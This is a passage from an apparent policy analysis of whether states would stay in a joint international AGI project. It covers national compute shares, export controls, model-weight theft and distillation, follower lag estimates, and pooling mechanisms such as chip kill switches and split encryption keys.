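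Researchers are harder to count. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, cites *The Economist* as finding that the United States and China lead the world in top AI researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, points out that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful moving to a rival program could help it a great deal. A government that leaves a joint project can recall its citizens but can't force them to return.

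### The United States

According to Epoch AI, 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that uses Epoch AI's data, puts it at 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

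Tullock's formula turns the 72 and 10 percent shares into rough odds for a two-sided race.

| Decisiveness, r | United States wins | China wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

These odds are based only on chips. Even at r = 0.5, though, leaving would be worth 0.57 to the United States in the worked example, while the 52 percent stake in Forethought's plan would be worth 0.49. At r = 1, leaving would be worth 0.70.

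The American government doesn't own this computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. If five developers shared the American supply equally, each would have about 14 percent of the world's new computing power, not much more than all Chinese companies combined. A national program would have to merge the developers, or pick one and direct the others' chips to it.

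Washington's authority over these firms is uneven. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. But Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes a 2025 lobbying effort, led by Nvidia and backed by the White House, that removed a chip-export measure from the annual defence bill. A president who believed AGI was close might exert far more control than either case suggests.

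A shortage of electricity could also slow an American program. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be short about 49 gigawatts of power by 2028. For comparison, ChinaTalk expects their total capacity to reach 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

### China

China has strong engineers and plenty of electricity, but too few good chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its expected output in H100-equivalents is 880,000 against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 percent.

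The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Much of Huawei's supply has come from foreign stockpiles and smuggling, and Epoch AI expects the stockpiles to run out this year. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made in 2028, its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

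By then the weakness of the chips themselves will matter more. Export controls keep China from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so SMIC, its main chipmaker, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC. Heffernan cites an estimate that 26 percent of SMIC's 7-nanometre output is usable, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's best chips will still be three to four years behind Nvidia's in 2030, the year Huawei plans to start stacking its circuits vertically.

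China can partly compensate by linking more chips together and giving them more power. It added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan. Horinger cost $6.4 billion and draws 170 megawatts. A site of the same design with the capacity of Colossus 2 would cost about $90 billion and draw 2.4 gigawatts. China could probably find the electricity, but the site would need more chips than Huawei's entire 2026 output.

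#### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers therefore use smuggled chips and rent others overseas. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented overseas supply a fifth of the computing power available to China in November 2026, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly the capacity of one Colossus 2. Most of the rented sites that Epoch AI tracks are in Johor, Malaysia.

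ChinaTalk also reports that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers could have obtained those chips only by renting or smuggling them. But the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If Meituan's claim is true, China can train a large model without foreign chips, though one such model wouldn't show that China could keep up with the frontier.

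#### Export controls in late 2026

In November BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, issued a rule to stop companies from avoiding those controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. Existing providers have ninety days to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American buyers.

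The rule's effect depends on enforcement, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will be strict. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional 10 percent of China's rented computing power that the rule blocks would delay China by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, and a lenient official could interpret that exemption broadly. It also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent in Virginia.

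Direct sales have also narrowed. Nvidia told investors in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. The Council on Foreign Relations had calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three further measures to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that they would restrict chip sales, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and require a way to locate exported chips. Congress had not yet passed the bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

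China has some ways to retaliate. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that China has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply.

China can train a competitive model, and it can stay near the frontier as long as it has access to foreign chips. It is unlikely to win the race to AGI through computing power before 2030, but it could win by stealing the leader's system, or if AGI turns out to depend more on an idea than on scale. Chip controls that widen the American lead would make China more willing to stay in a joint project with the United States, but would also give the United States more reason to leave.

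### Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia

Countries other than the United States and China have received about 18 percent of AI computing power since 2022. Much of it serves American or Chinese companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that we can't tell who uses a cluster from its location. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, attributes nearly all estimated frontier training compute to the United States and China.

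Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that Europe has about 5 percent of the world's computing power and expects its share to be roughly the same in 2031. France is the European Union's strongest candidate for a national program because it has its own model developer, Mistral, and plentiful nuclear power. Yet the first phase of the European Future AI Initiative is expected to mobilise only about a thousandth of what Forethought estimates a frontier training run will cost at the end of the decade. A program run by the whole union would have more money, but 27 governments would have to agree on where to build it and who controls it.

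The United Kingdom has excellent researchers, but many of them work in London for Google DeepMind, which is American-owned. The British government would have to hire them away or take over part of a foreign company. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan as playing marginal roles in large AI clusters.

The Gulf states have money and energy, but they need American permission to get chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule requires a licence for shipments to the United Arab Emirates unless they involve only preapproved organisations. A Gulf state that left a joint project against American wishes would keep the chips already on its soil and probably get no more. A long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could also slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, Epoch AI warned in April.

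South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung also manufactures advanced processors, so the country has more of the chip supply chain at home than any other middle power. South Korea still needs Dutch lithography machines and, for the best AI chips, American designs. Japan has capital and engineers, but little AI computing power for an economy of its size.

India has many engineers and a huge domestic market, but it buys its advanced chips abroad. The November rule doesn't name India among the countries that need licences, though National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule lets the bureau add other countries.

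The last column of this table is a judgement about each state's prospects over the next few years.

| State | Latest evidence | Source | What it could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% of new AI computing power, first half of 2026 | Banyan Hill | Win, if foreign suppliers cooperate |
| China | About 10% of AI computing power since 2022 | Epoch AI, October 2026 | Train a competitive model; stay at the frontier with foreign chips |
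| European Union, including France | Under 5% of frontier computing power | MUFG, February 2026 | Train a competitive model |
| United Kingdom | Marginal role in large AI clusters | *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, April 2025 | Perhaps train a competitive model |
| Gulf states | Licence required for chips to the Emirates | Holland & Knight, December 2026 | Train a competitive model with American permission |
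| Japan | Marginal role in large AI clusters | *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, April 2025 | Perhaps train a competitive model |
| South Korea | Advanced processors made by Samsung | ChinaTalk, November 2026 | Train a competitive model |
| India | Part of the 18% outside the United States and China | Epoch AI, October 2026 | Little at the frontier without far more chips |

### States that can withhold chips but can't race

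The Netherlands couldn't win a race to AGI, but it could make the race harder for others. According to MIRI's list of chokepoints in the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all AI processors, and two Korean companies and one American company dominate high-bandwidth memory. Japan supplies critical materials.

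These states' threats would take effect at different speeds. If Taiwan stopped shipping processors, a racing state would feel it within months. With world capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70 percent of AI computing power is less than a year old, so a state that got no new chips for a year would have only about 30 percent of the computing power it expected. A Dutch ban on new machines would take longer to matter, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they had. But Zhang (2026) explains in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that they also rely on ASML for maintenance. Withdrawing that would hurt sooner. The speed of Japan's threat would depend on how much material the chipmakers had in stock.

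Huawei's difficulties are the best evidence of South Korea's leverage. Huawei can design processors and have them made in China, but it can't get enough memory to go with them.

Such an embargo could reverse even a large American lead. Suppose the United States has 72% of the world's computing power when it leaves a joint project, and the remaining members have 10%. If suppliers then sent every new chip to the project, it would overtake the United States in about five months. If half of the new chips went elsewhere, it would take eight months. The actual reversal would be slower, because the members would need to find buildings and power for millions of chips.

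The suppliers would also need each other. Taiwan isn't among the founding members Forethought proposes, and without it the others couldn't replace the chips they withheld. American companies design most AI chips, and the United States could cut off those designs and withdraw the military protection that Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on. An embargo that stopped TSMC from selling to its largest customers would also be very expensive for Taiwan.

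The MATCH Act, the equipment measure in the defence bill, shows that Washington thinks it shares this leverage with its allies. Under the Senate version, the United States would first ask allies to match its restrictions on China. If they had not done so after 150 days, or up to 240 with an extension, it could itself restrict equipment from foreign manufacturers, including repairs and software updates. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing in November that his government was working to keep the act from passing. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales this year, down from 29 percent in 2025. The act would also make it harder for suppliers to threaten to sell to China instead of the United States.

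### An "Airbus for AGI"

Smaller states might do better by leaving together. The internal-stability test covers only states that leave alone, so a project could pass it and still lose several members at once.

In Forethought's plan, the eight founders other than the United States share 15 percent of the equity. A founder that left alone would need about an 8 percent chance of winning to justify the cost of its own program. If all eight left together, they could share the cost of one program and would need a combined chance of 23 percent, or under 3 percent each.

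The eight would probably still fall short. A generous assumption is that they control half of the computing power outside the United States and China, or 9 percent of the world's total. In a three-way race with those two countries, they would then win about 10 percent of the time at r = 1 and 20 percent at r = 0.5. Waiting wouldn't obviously help, since Europe 2031 projects that all the countries outside the United States and China will together have about 16 percent of the world's computing power in 2031.

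The original Airbus could sell planes throughout the more than thirty years it took to deliver as many aircraft as Boeing. If AGI resembled that market, with W = 0.4, the eight could expect 0.49 from leaving even with a 10 percent chance of coming first, because the losers would keep so much. A 15 percent stake might well be worth less than that. A group of middle powers therefore has the strongest case for its own program when AGI is not a winner-take-all prize. If the winner takes everything, the group would be giving up a modest but fairly safe share for a small chance of winning.

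Forethought treats the idea mainly as a threat to get the United States to take part in a joint project, and thinks these states could build the capability only if AGI is further away. The group could threaten to cut corners on safety or to sell its model weights to China. Both threats could frighten the US government even if the group had little chance of winning, but the group would also face the consequences of carrying them out.

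The eight states' most credible threat would be to combine a modest program with an embargo. They include the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, so they could withhold chipmaking machines, memory and materials from the United States while they built their own program. This would reduce the American chance of winning far more than it raised theirs, and China, which would have no part in the embargo, might gain the most.

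## How long could a solo winner keep the prize to itself?

A state with too few chips to win the race to AGI may still be able to copy the winner's system. If it does so quickly enough, the winner never gains a lasting advantage, so states have less reason to leave the joint project. The follower could steal the finished model or the ideas behind it, train its own model on the winner's outputs, hire the winner's staff, or make the same discoveries itself.

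### Stealing the model

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who copies the weights can run the model immediately and adapt it without doing any research.

A follower that steals the leader's model still needs computing power to run it. China has received about a seventh as much computing power as the United States since 2022, so if both ran the same model on all their chips, China could run about one copy for every seven American ones. The leader could also train the next model sooner. A theft therefore lets the follower catch up only temporarily, and it needs more chips or another theft to keep up.

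*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels. A developer at each level should be able to stop the attackers listed in the same row of the table.

| Security level | Attackers | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
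| SL3 | Criminal groups and disgruntled employees | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

Even the most expensive theft operation would cost no more than about a twelfth as much as the chips for a site the size of Colossus 2, so a state without the money to join the race may well be able to afford one.

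Developers don't publish their security levels, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker notes that some researchers still keep weights on their own machines, including laptops, though developers will probably confine them to data centres. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026, and IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. Any given company is unlikely to have reached it already.

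AI may also make theft cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which researchers used GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to attack the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers had published security fixes but not yet shipped them, and the model turned these fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, which is the entire budget of an amateur in the table.

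### Stealing or rediscovering the ideas

A stolen idea can improve every model the follower trains afterwards, though it doesn't give the follower a working system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year.

A state needs chips, data and engineers to make use of an idea. A follower that knew everything the leader knew but had a seventh of its computing power would still be well behind. To make up the difference with ideas alone, it would need methods almost two years ahead of the leader's.

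The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of a follower that used good ideas to compensate for a lack of chips. Its V3 and R1 models matched leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power. But DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3's final training run excludes the earlier research, and analysts estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware.

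Ideas are also harder to protect than weights, because people carry them in their heads. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts which attacks were feasible, the experts thought even amateurs could exploit former employees. A scientist who moves to a rival leaves behind the weights and the chips but brings practical knowledge that no document contains, much as A. Q. Khan brought centrifuge know-how from the Netherlands to Pakistan. A state that left a joint project would be especially exposed, since its former partners would know whom to recruit.

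The main defence against leaks is to let each person know only part of the work. At the highest levels of security, this means isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel, all of which slow research. One government could probably impose such rules more easily than nine, so a solo program might leak less than the joint project it left.

Security cannot stop a rival from making the same discovery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some ideas to stay exclusive for weeks and others for years. Sometimes a follower only needs to learn that an approach works. For example, outsiders could easily see that models did better when they reasoned before answering, and could then work out how to build such models themselves.

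Rediscovery still takes experiments, which require chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

### Learning from the model's answers

A follower can also put questions to the leader's model and train its own model on the answers. Engineers call this distillation, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over using it on a rival's model without permission. A follower that does this gains some of the model's skills but not its weights, and it still needs a capable model of its own to train. It also can't distill a model that the leader never lets outsiders use.

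In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distilling their models (Michigan Public, 2026). Anthropic named DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI. It counted 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, also accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against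 them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

China's foreign ministry called the US charge of AI theft "slander", according to 4o4 AI's *US accuses China of industrial-scale AI theft*, which relays an Ars Technica report. China's complaint about an American AI monopoly, which the Associated Press reported in September, was also a reply to US charges of extraction. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai presents the memo as part of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open models.

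The American companies have a commercial motive because they compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic's figures are its own count. The figures could still be accurate, and a charge of monopoly doesn't explain the accounts.

Even if the accusations are entirely true, distillation can explain only part of China's progress. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 16 million exchanges would produce 16 billion tokens. Developers train large models from scratch on trillions, so copying on this scale would mainly refine an existing model. Kratsios himself said that the copies sell for less but don't match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

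Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be an example of how quickly a lead can shrink. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treated it as one, since the model rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. But when British and American government institutes tested K3 on exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap, though a shortage of chips could also explain it.

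### How far behind are the followers?

The best current measurements compare closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison gives a rough idea of how far China trails the United States.

Epoch AI finds that the best open models have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months. Another Epoch AI finding, shared on Hacker News, puts the average lag for Chinese models since 2023 at seven months.

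The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cyber skills of open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own cyber index.

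These lags may make followers look closer than they are. They measure how long ago a closed model first reached the follower's level, and the follower may need longer than that to reach the current frontier. In yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

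*How far behind are open models?* also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, compared with private tests that developers can't prepare for. Every measurement starts from the day a model was released, so if the leader had already used its model internally for three months, a measured lag of four months would actually be seven.

AISI adds that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber capability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

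The company in first place on Epoch AI's index changed six times between April 2025 and April 2026, based on the index's scores and release dates. OpenAI lost first place once to xAI and twice to Google, and regained it each time. Some of the leads were much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. All three companies are American, so the United States kept first place even as the leading company changed.

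Followers can also take a leader's customers before they match its best model. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 a task for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the latest open models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Copying may therefore erode the commercial part of the prize well before the military part, which could depend on skills that only the best model has.

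### How long would a lead survive?

Suppose a rival is equally likely to copy the leader's system on any given day, and that this takes four months on average. The probability that the leader is still alone after t months is then

e^(−t/4).

This assumes that a rival could succeed on the first day. A real rival might first have to obtain the model and then build the means to use it, so the last column of the table splits the process into two stages that average two months each.

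| Months needed to make the lead lasting | Lead survives, one stage | Lead survives, two stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 91% |
| 2 | 61% | 74% |
| 4 | 37% | 41% |
| 6 | 22% | 20% |
| 12 | 5% | 2% |

Four months is a round number based on Epoch AI's lag, and nobody knows how quickly a rival would copy AGI. But in this example, the outcome depends heavily on how much time the leader needs. A rival will almost certainly have copied the system first if turning AI into military power takes years, as Fearon argues, but the leader has a reasonable chance if a few months are enough, as Aschenbrenner thinks they might be.

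It also shows why protecting the weights may not be enough. Suppose there are five independent routes, each of which leaks once in 20 months on average, so that together they leak once in four months. Closing one completely raises the average only to five months, and a lead that has to last 12 months would survive only 9 percent of the time.

Suppose W is 1 if the lead survives and 0.3 if a rival copies the system in time. As in the earlier example, the front-runner leaves the joint project if its lead is more than about 55 percent likely to survive. If a leak happens every four months on average, it would have to secure a lasting lead within about 2.4 months. If leaks were half as frequent, it would have 4.8 months. Better security at the front-runner can therefore make leaving more attractive.

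In the example, the lead ends once a follower has a copy. But a follower with a seventh of the leader's chips might still lose even with a copy, so these numbers overstate the risk of leaks for a front-runner with far more computing power.

### What leaks do to a joint project

The project's own system can leak too. This weakens the project's main sanction, because denying a former member access to AGI matters little if it can get a copy elsewhere. Small members might then leave even if they don't intend to race. Suppose a founder's stake is worth 0.02, a free copy of the system would be worth 0.05 to it, and there is an even chance of one appearing in time. The founder can expect 0.025 from leaving and waiting, which is more than its stake, and it also escapes the limits on its own training.

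Copies could also be dangerous. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that nobody can recall the copies. A state outside the project could therefore gain a powerful system without accepting the project's precautions. But if such a leak is equally likely whether a member stays or leaves, the harm does not affect that member's decision.

A leader that fears leaks also has a reason to hurry. Suppose it can use its system after two months, with a 30 percent risk of disaster, or after six months of safety work, with a 10 percent risk. If leaks come every four months on average, its chance of avoiding both a leak and a disaster is 42 percent if it acts early and 20 percent if it waits. If leaks come every two years on average, those chances are 64 percent and 70 percent, so waiting is better. Stronger security could therefore make a solo winner more careful,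 though it also makes leaving the project more tempting.

Rivals might also hurry. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But they warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis. A rival that expected to steal the system next month might wait, but only if its leaders trusted their spies to succeed.

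### If AI did the research

Today's lags arise while people still direct most AI research. If AI systems took over that work, a lag of the same number of months could mean a much larger gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that computing power for training grows about fivefold a year. Better methods add a threefold gain each year, so a four-month lead gives the leader about 2.5 times as much effective computing power as its rival. If automation made methods improve five times as fast, the same lead would give it about 11 times as much.

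A leader could also stop releasing its best models and use them only for research. Rivals would then be unable to train on those models' answers and might not know what they had to match. They would also have fewer chips to run their own AI researchers.

But theft would become more valuable. Today a thief who copies a model's weights still needs researchers to build the next model. If the stolen model could do that research, the thief would need only enough chips to run many copies of it. States would probably spend more on stealing such a system, and could use AI to help them do it.

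In the leak formula, only the ratio between the time a leader needs and the average time before a leak matters. If automation cut both to a fifth, the lead would be no safer. But recruiting a spy inside a laboratory may still take months, even if AI research becomes much faster. If only the leader's work sped up, a leader who once needed 12 months would need 2.4, and the chance of keeping the lead that long would rise from 5 to 55 percent, which is about the point at which the front-runner in the example leaves the project. But building factories and training soldiers might not speed up nearly as much.

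## Can pooling compute and talent remove the option to leave?

To race alone, a member needs chips, researchers and a recent model to build on. A joint project could take charge of all three, so a member that left would have little to race with. Its chance of winning alone (p) would fall, and the cost of its solo program (k) would rise because it would have to pay again for what it had already given to the project.

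The extra cost of leaving probably matters less than the lower odds of winning. In the worked example with W = 1 and C = 0, a front-runner with a 69 percent chance of winning expects 0.538 from leaving and 0.475 from an equal stake. It would stay in the project if leaving meant forfeiting property worth another 0.063. But if building AGI first were worth $10 trillion, that property would be worth about $630 billion, well over half of the world's yearly capital spending on AI.

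### One host and two partners

Three countries own 100 units of computing power between them. The host has 60 and each of its two partners has 20. With r = 2 in Tullock's formula, the host would beat the united partners 69 percent of the time.

The host now commits 40 units to a joint project and keeps 20 for other uses, and the partners commit all of theirs. Of the 80 pooled units, 40 are in the host's territory and 40 are in one partner's. The table shows each country's chance of winning if it leaves and the other two stay together.

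| Who leaves | Before pooling | After pooling, if it can seize what it hosts | After pooling, if kill switches disable what it seizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 69% | 69% | 20% |
| Partner with a data centre | 6% | 31% | 0% |
| Partner without one | 6% | 0% | 0% |

If the host can seize the chips on its soil, it leaves with 60 units against 40, as if it had never pooled anything. If kill switches disable those chips, it leaves with 20 against 40. Pooling therefore binds a member that hosts no chips, with or without kill switches, but it binds the host only if they work.

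The partner with the data centre could seize twice as many chips as it put in. If its stake were worth 0.2, matching its original share of the chips, it would expect 0.21 from leaving and 0.19 from staying, so pooling would give it a reason to leave that it didn't have before. Dividing the data centre equally between the two partners would bring each one's chance of winning after leaving back down to 6 percent.

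Imperfect locks can still keep the host in the project. The host leaves an equal project only if its chance of winning is above 62 percent, so it would have to be about 85 percent sure of defeating the locks. But if it kept more than about 39 of its 60 units out of the project, it would leave even if the locks were certain to work.

The requirement is harder for the United States to meet. This estimate uses its 72 percent share of recent computing power and the generous 9 percent assumed earlier for the other eight founders in Forethought's plan. With half the project's chips outside the United States, Washington would have to commit at least 41 of its 72 percentage points and let about 16 of those 41 go abroad.

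### Where should the data centres be?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies, with its clusters in the United States under the protection of American security agencies. That would be efficient, but it would put all 80 pooled units in the example on the host's soil. The host could then leave with its 20 private units and face partners who had none, even if every kill switch worked.

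Forethought would place half of the chips in other founding countries. Belfield warns that spreading a cluster makes training slower, secrets harder to keep and the work harder to monitor. He cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. At that rate, 80 units spread across sites would do the work of 35 to 47, fewer than the host's original 60.

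That penalty probably overstates the problem for a well-funded project. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Google trained its Gemini 1 and 1.5 models across several data centres, with links fast enough to use ordinary training methods. A joint project could also train its main model at one site and use the other for experiments. But as distributed training improves, it becomes easier for a member to hide a banned program by dividing it among small sites.

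### How would kill switches work?

A host that seized a data centre could cut its links to the outside world, so an "off" signal might never arrive. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes chips that stop unless someone keeps telling them to continue. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would control some essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. It would work as follows:

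1. When the chip powers on, every block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls with each operation.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so the remaining members could soon stop seized chips just by refusing to renew their licences.

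The rule for issuing licences matters as much as the hardware. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to the kill switches. If one country could use them alone, a departing host could also shut down the chips abroad. In the example, the host's 20 private units would then face no competing compute. Belfield describes a design in which all parties must approve a training run. It has the same flaw, because the host could stop the project's work by refusing to sign.

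A licence that needs approval from any six of the nine founders would avoid this. If the host seized chips, the other eight founders could keep their own running, and the host could not restart the ones it had seized. The rule would have to count founders rather than equity, because the United States holds 52 percent of the voting shares and the others could not outvote it.

Requiring six founders to agree to a shutdown would also prevent accidental ones. If each of nine governments could trigger a shutdown alone and had a 2 percent chance a year of doing so by mistake, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be about 17 percent a year.

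### How would split weights work?

Forethought proposes encrypting the project's model weights and giving each founder part of the key, so that two-thirds of the founders would be needed to unlock them. Cryptographers can split a key this way using the fact that two points determine a straight line. If the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, any two people who each hold a point on the line can find it. Neither can find it alone, because lines of any slope can pass through a single point. For nine founders, the same method would use a curve that takes six points to determine, so the United States would need five partners to unlock the weights.

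This protects a stored model, but to use the model, the project has to decrypt it inside working chips, half of which would be in the United States. The protection then depends on secure areas of the chip that even the chip's owner can't read. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, and the start-up Mithril Security have built a proof of concept for running a confidential model on hardware owned by someone the model's owner doesn't trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) found that such protection on Nvidia's H100s did not yet cover work shared among many chips, such as frontier training.

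Taking a model may also be much easier than taking a data centre. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) warns that one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model. A host would need to unlock thousands of chips to train the next model.

### What exists today?

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related ways to govern AI, from those that governments could use now to those that are only ideas. The table draws partly on these ratings.

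| Way of pooling | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips committed to the project | Shared public supercomputers | A joint project that holds its members' AI chips |
| Ban on outside training | Inspections and power monitoring | Tamper-resistant counters on the chips |
| Data centres spread across members | Company training runs across several sites | A frontier run shared by governments |
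| Kill switches | Commercial licences that unlock processor features | Hardened off-switches in AI chips |
| Joint approval of training runs | Only proposals | A prototype |
| Encrypted, split weights | Key splitting and a prototype for using a confidential model | Proven protection for a large cluster |
| Researchers under project contracts | Ordinary employment contracts | A way to enforce them against a government |

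Ansari cites an estimate that counters on the chips would take leading firms 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. The spread could be faster if AI computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. If every new chip had locks, unlocked chips would supply about 30 percent of total computing power after one year and 9 percent after two. The project would still spend its first years without the locks that bind its host.

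A ban on outside training could start sooner. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single joint project, a moratorium on other advanced training, and export controls against countries that don't join or don't comply. A ban would leave a member without a recent model or a practised team, but the member would keep the chips it uses for other purposes. A ban also has loopholes. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, as 58 separate jobs, each too small to attract attention.

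### Could the host defeat the locks?

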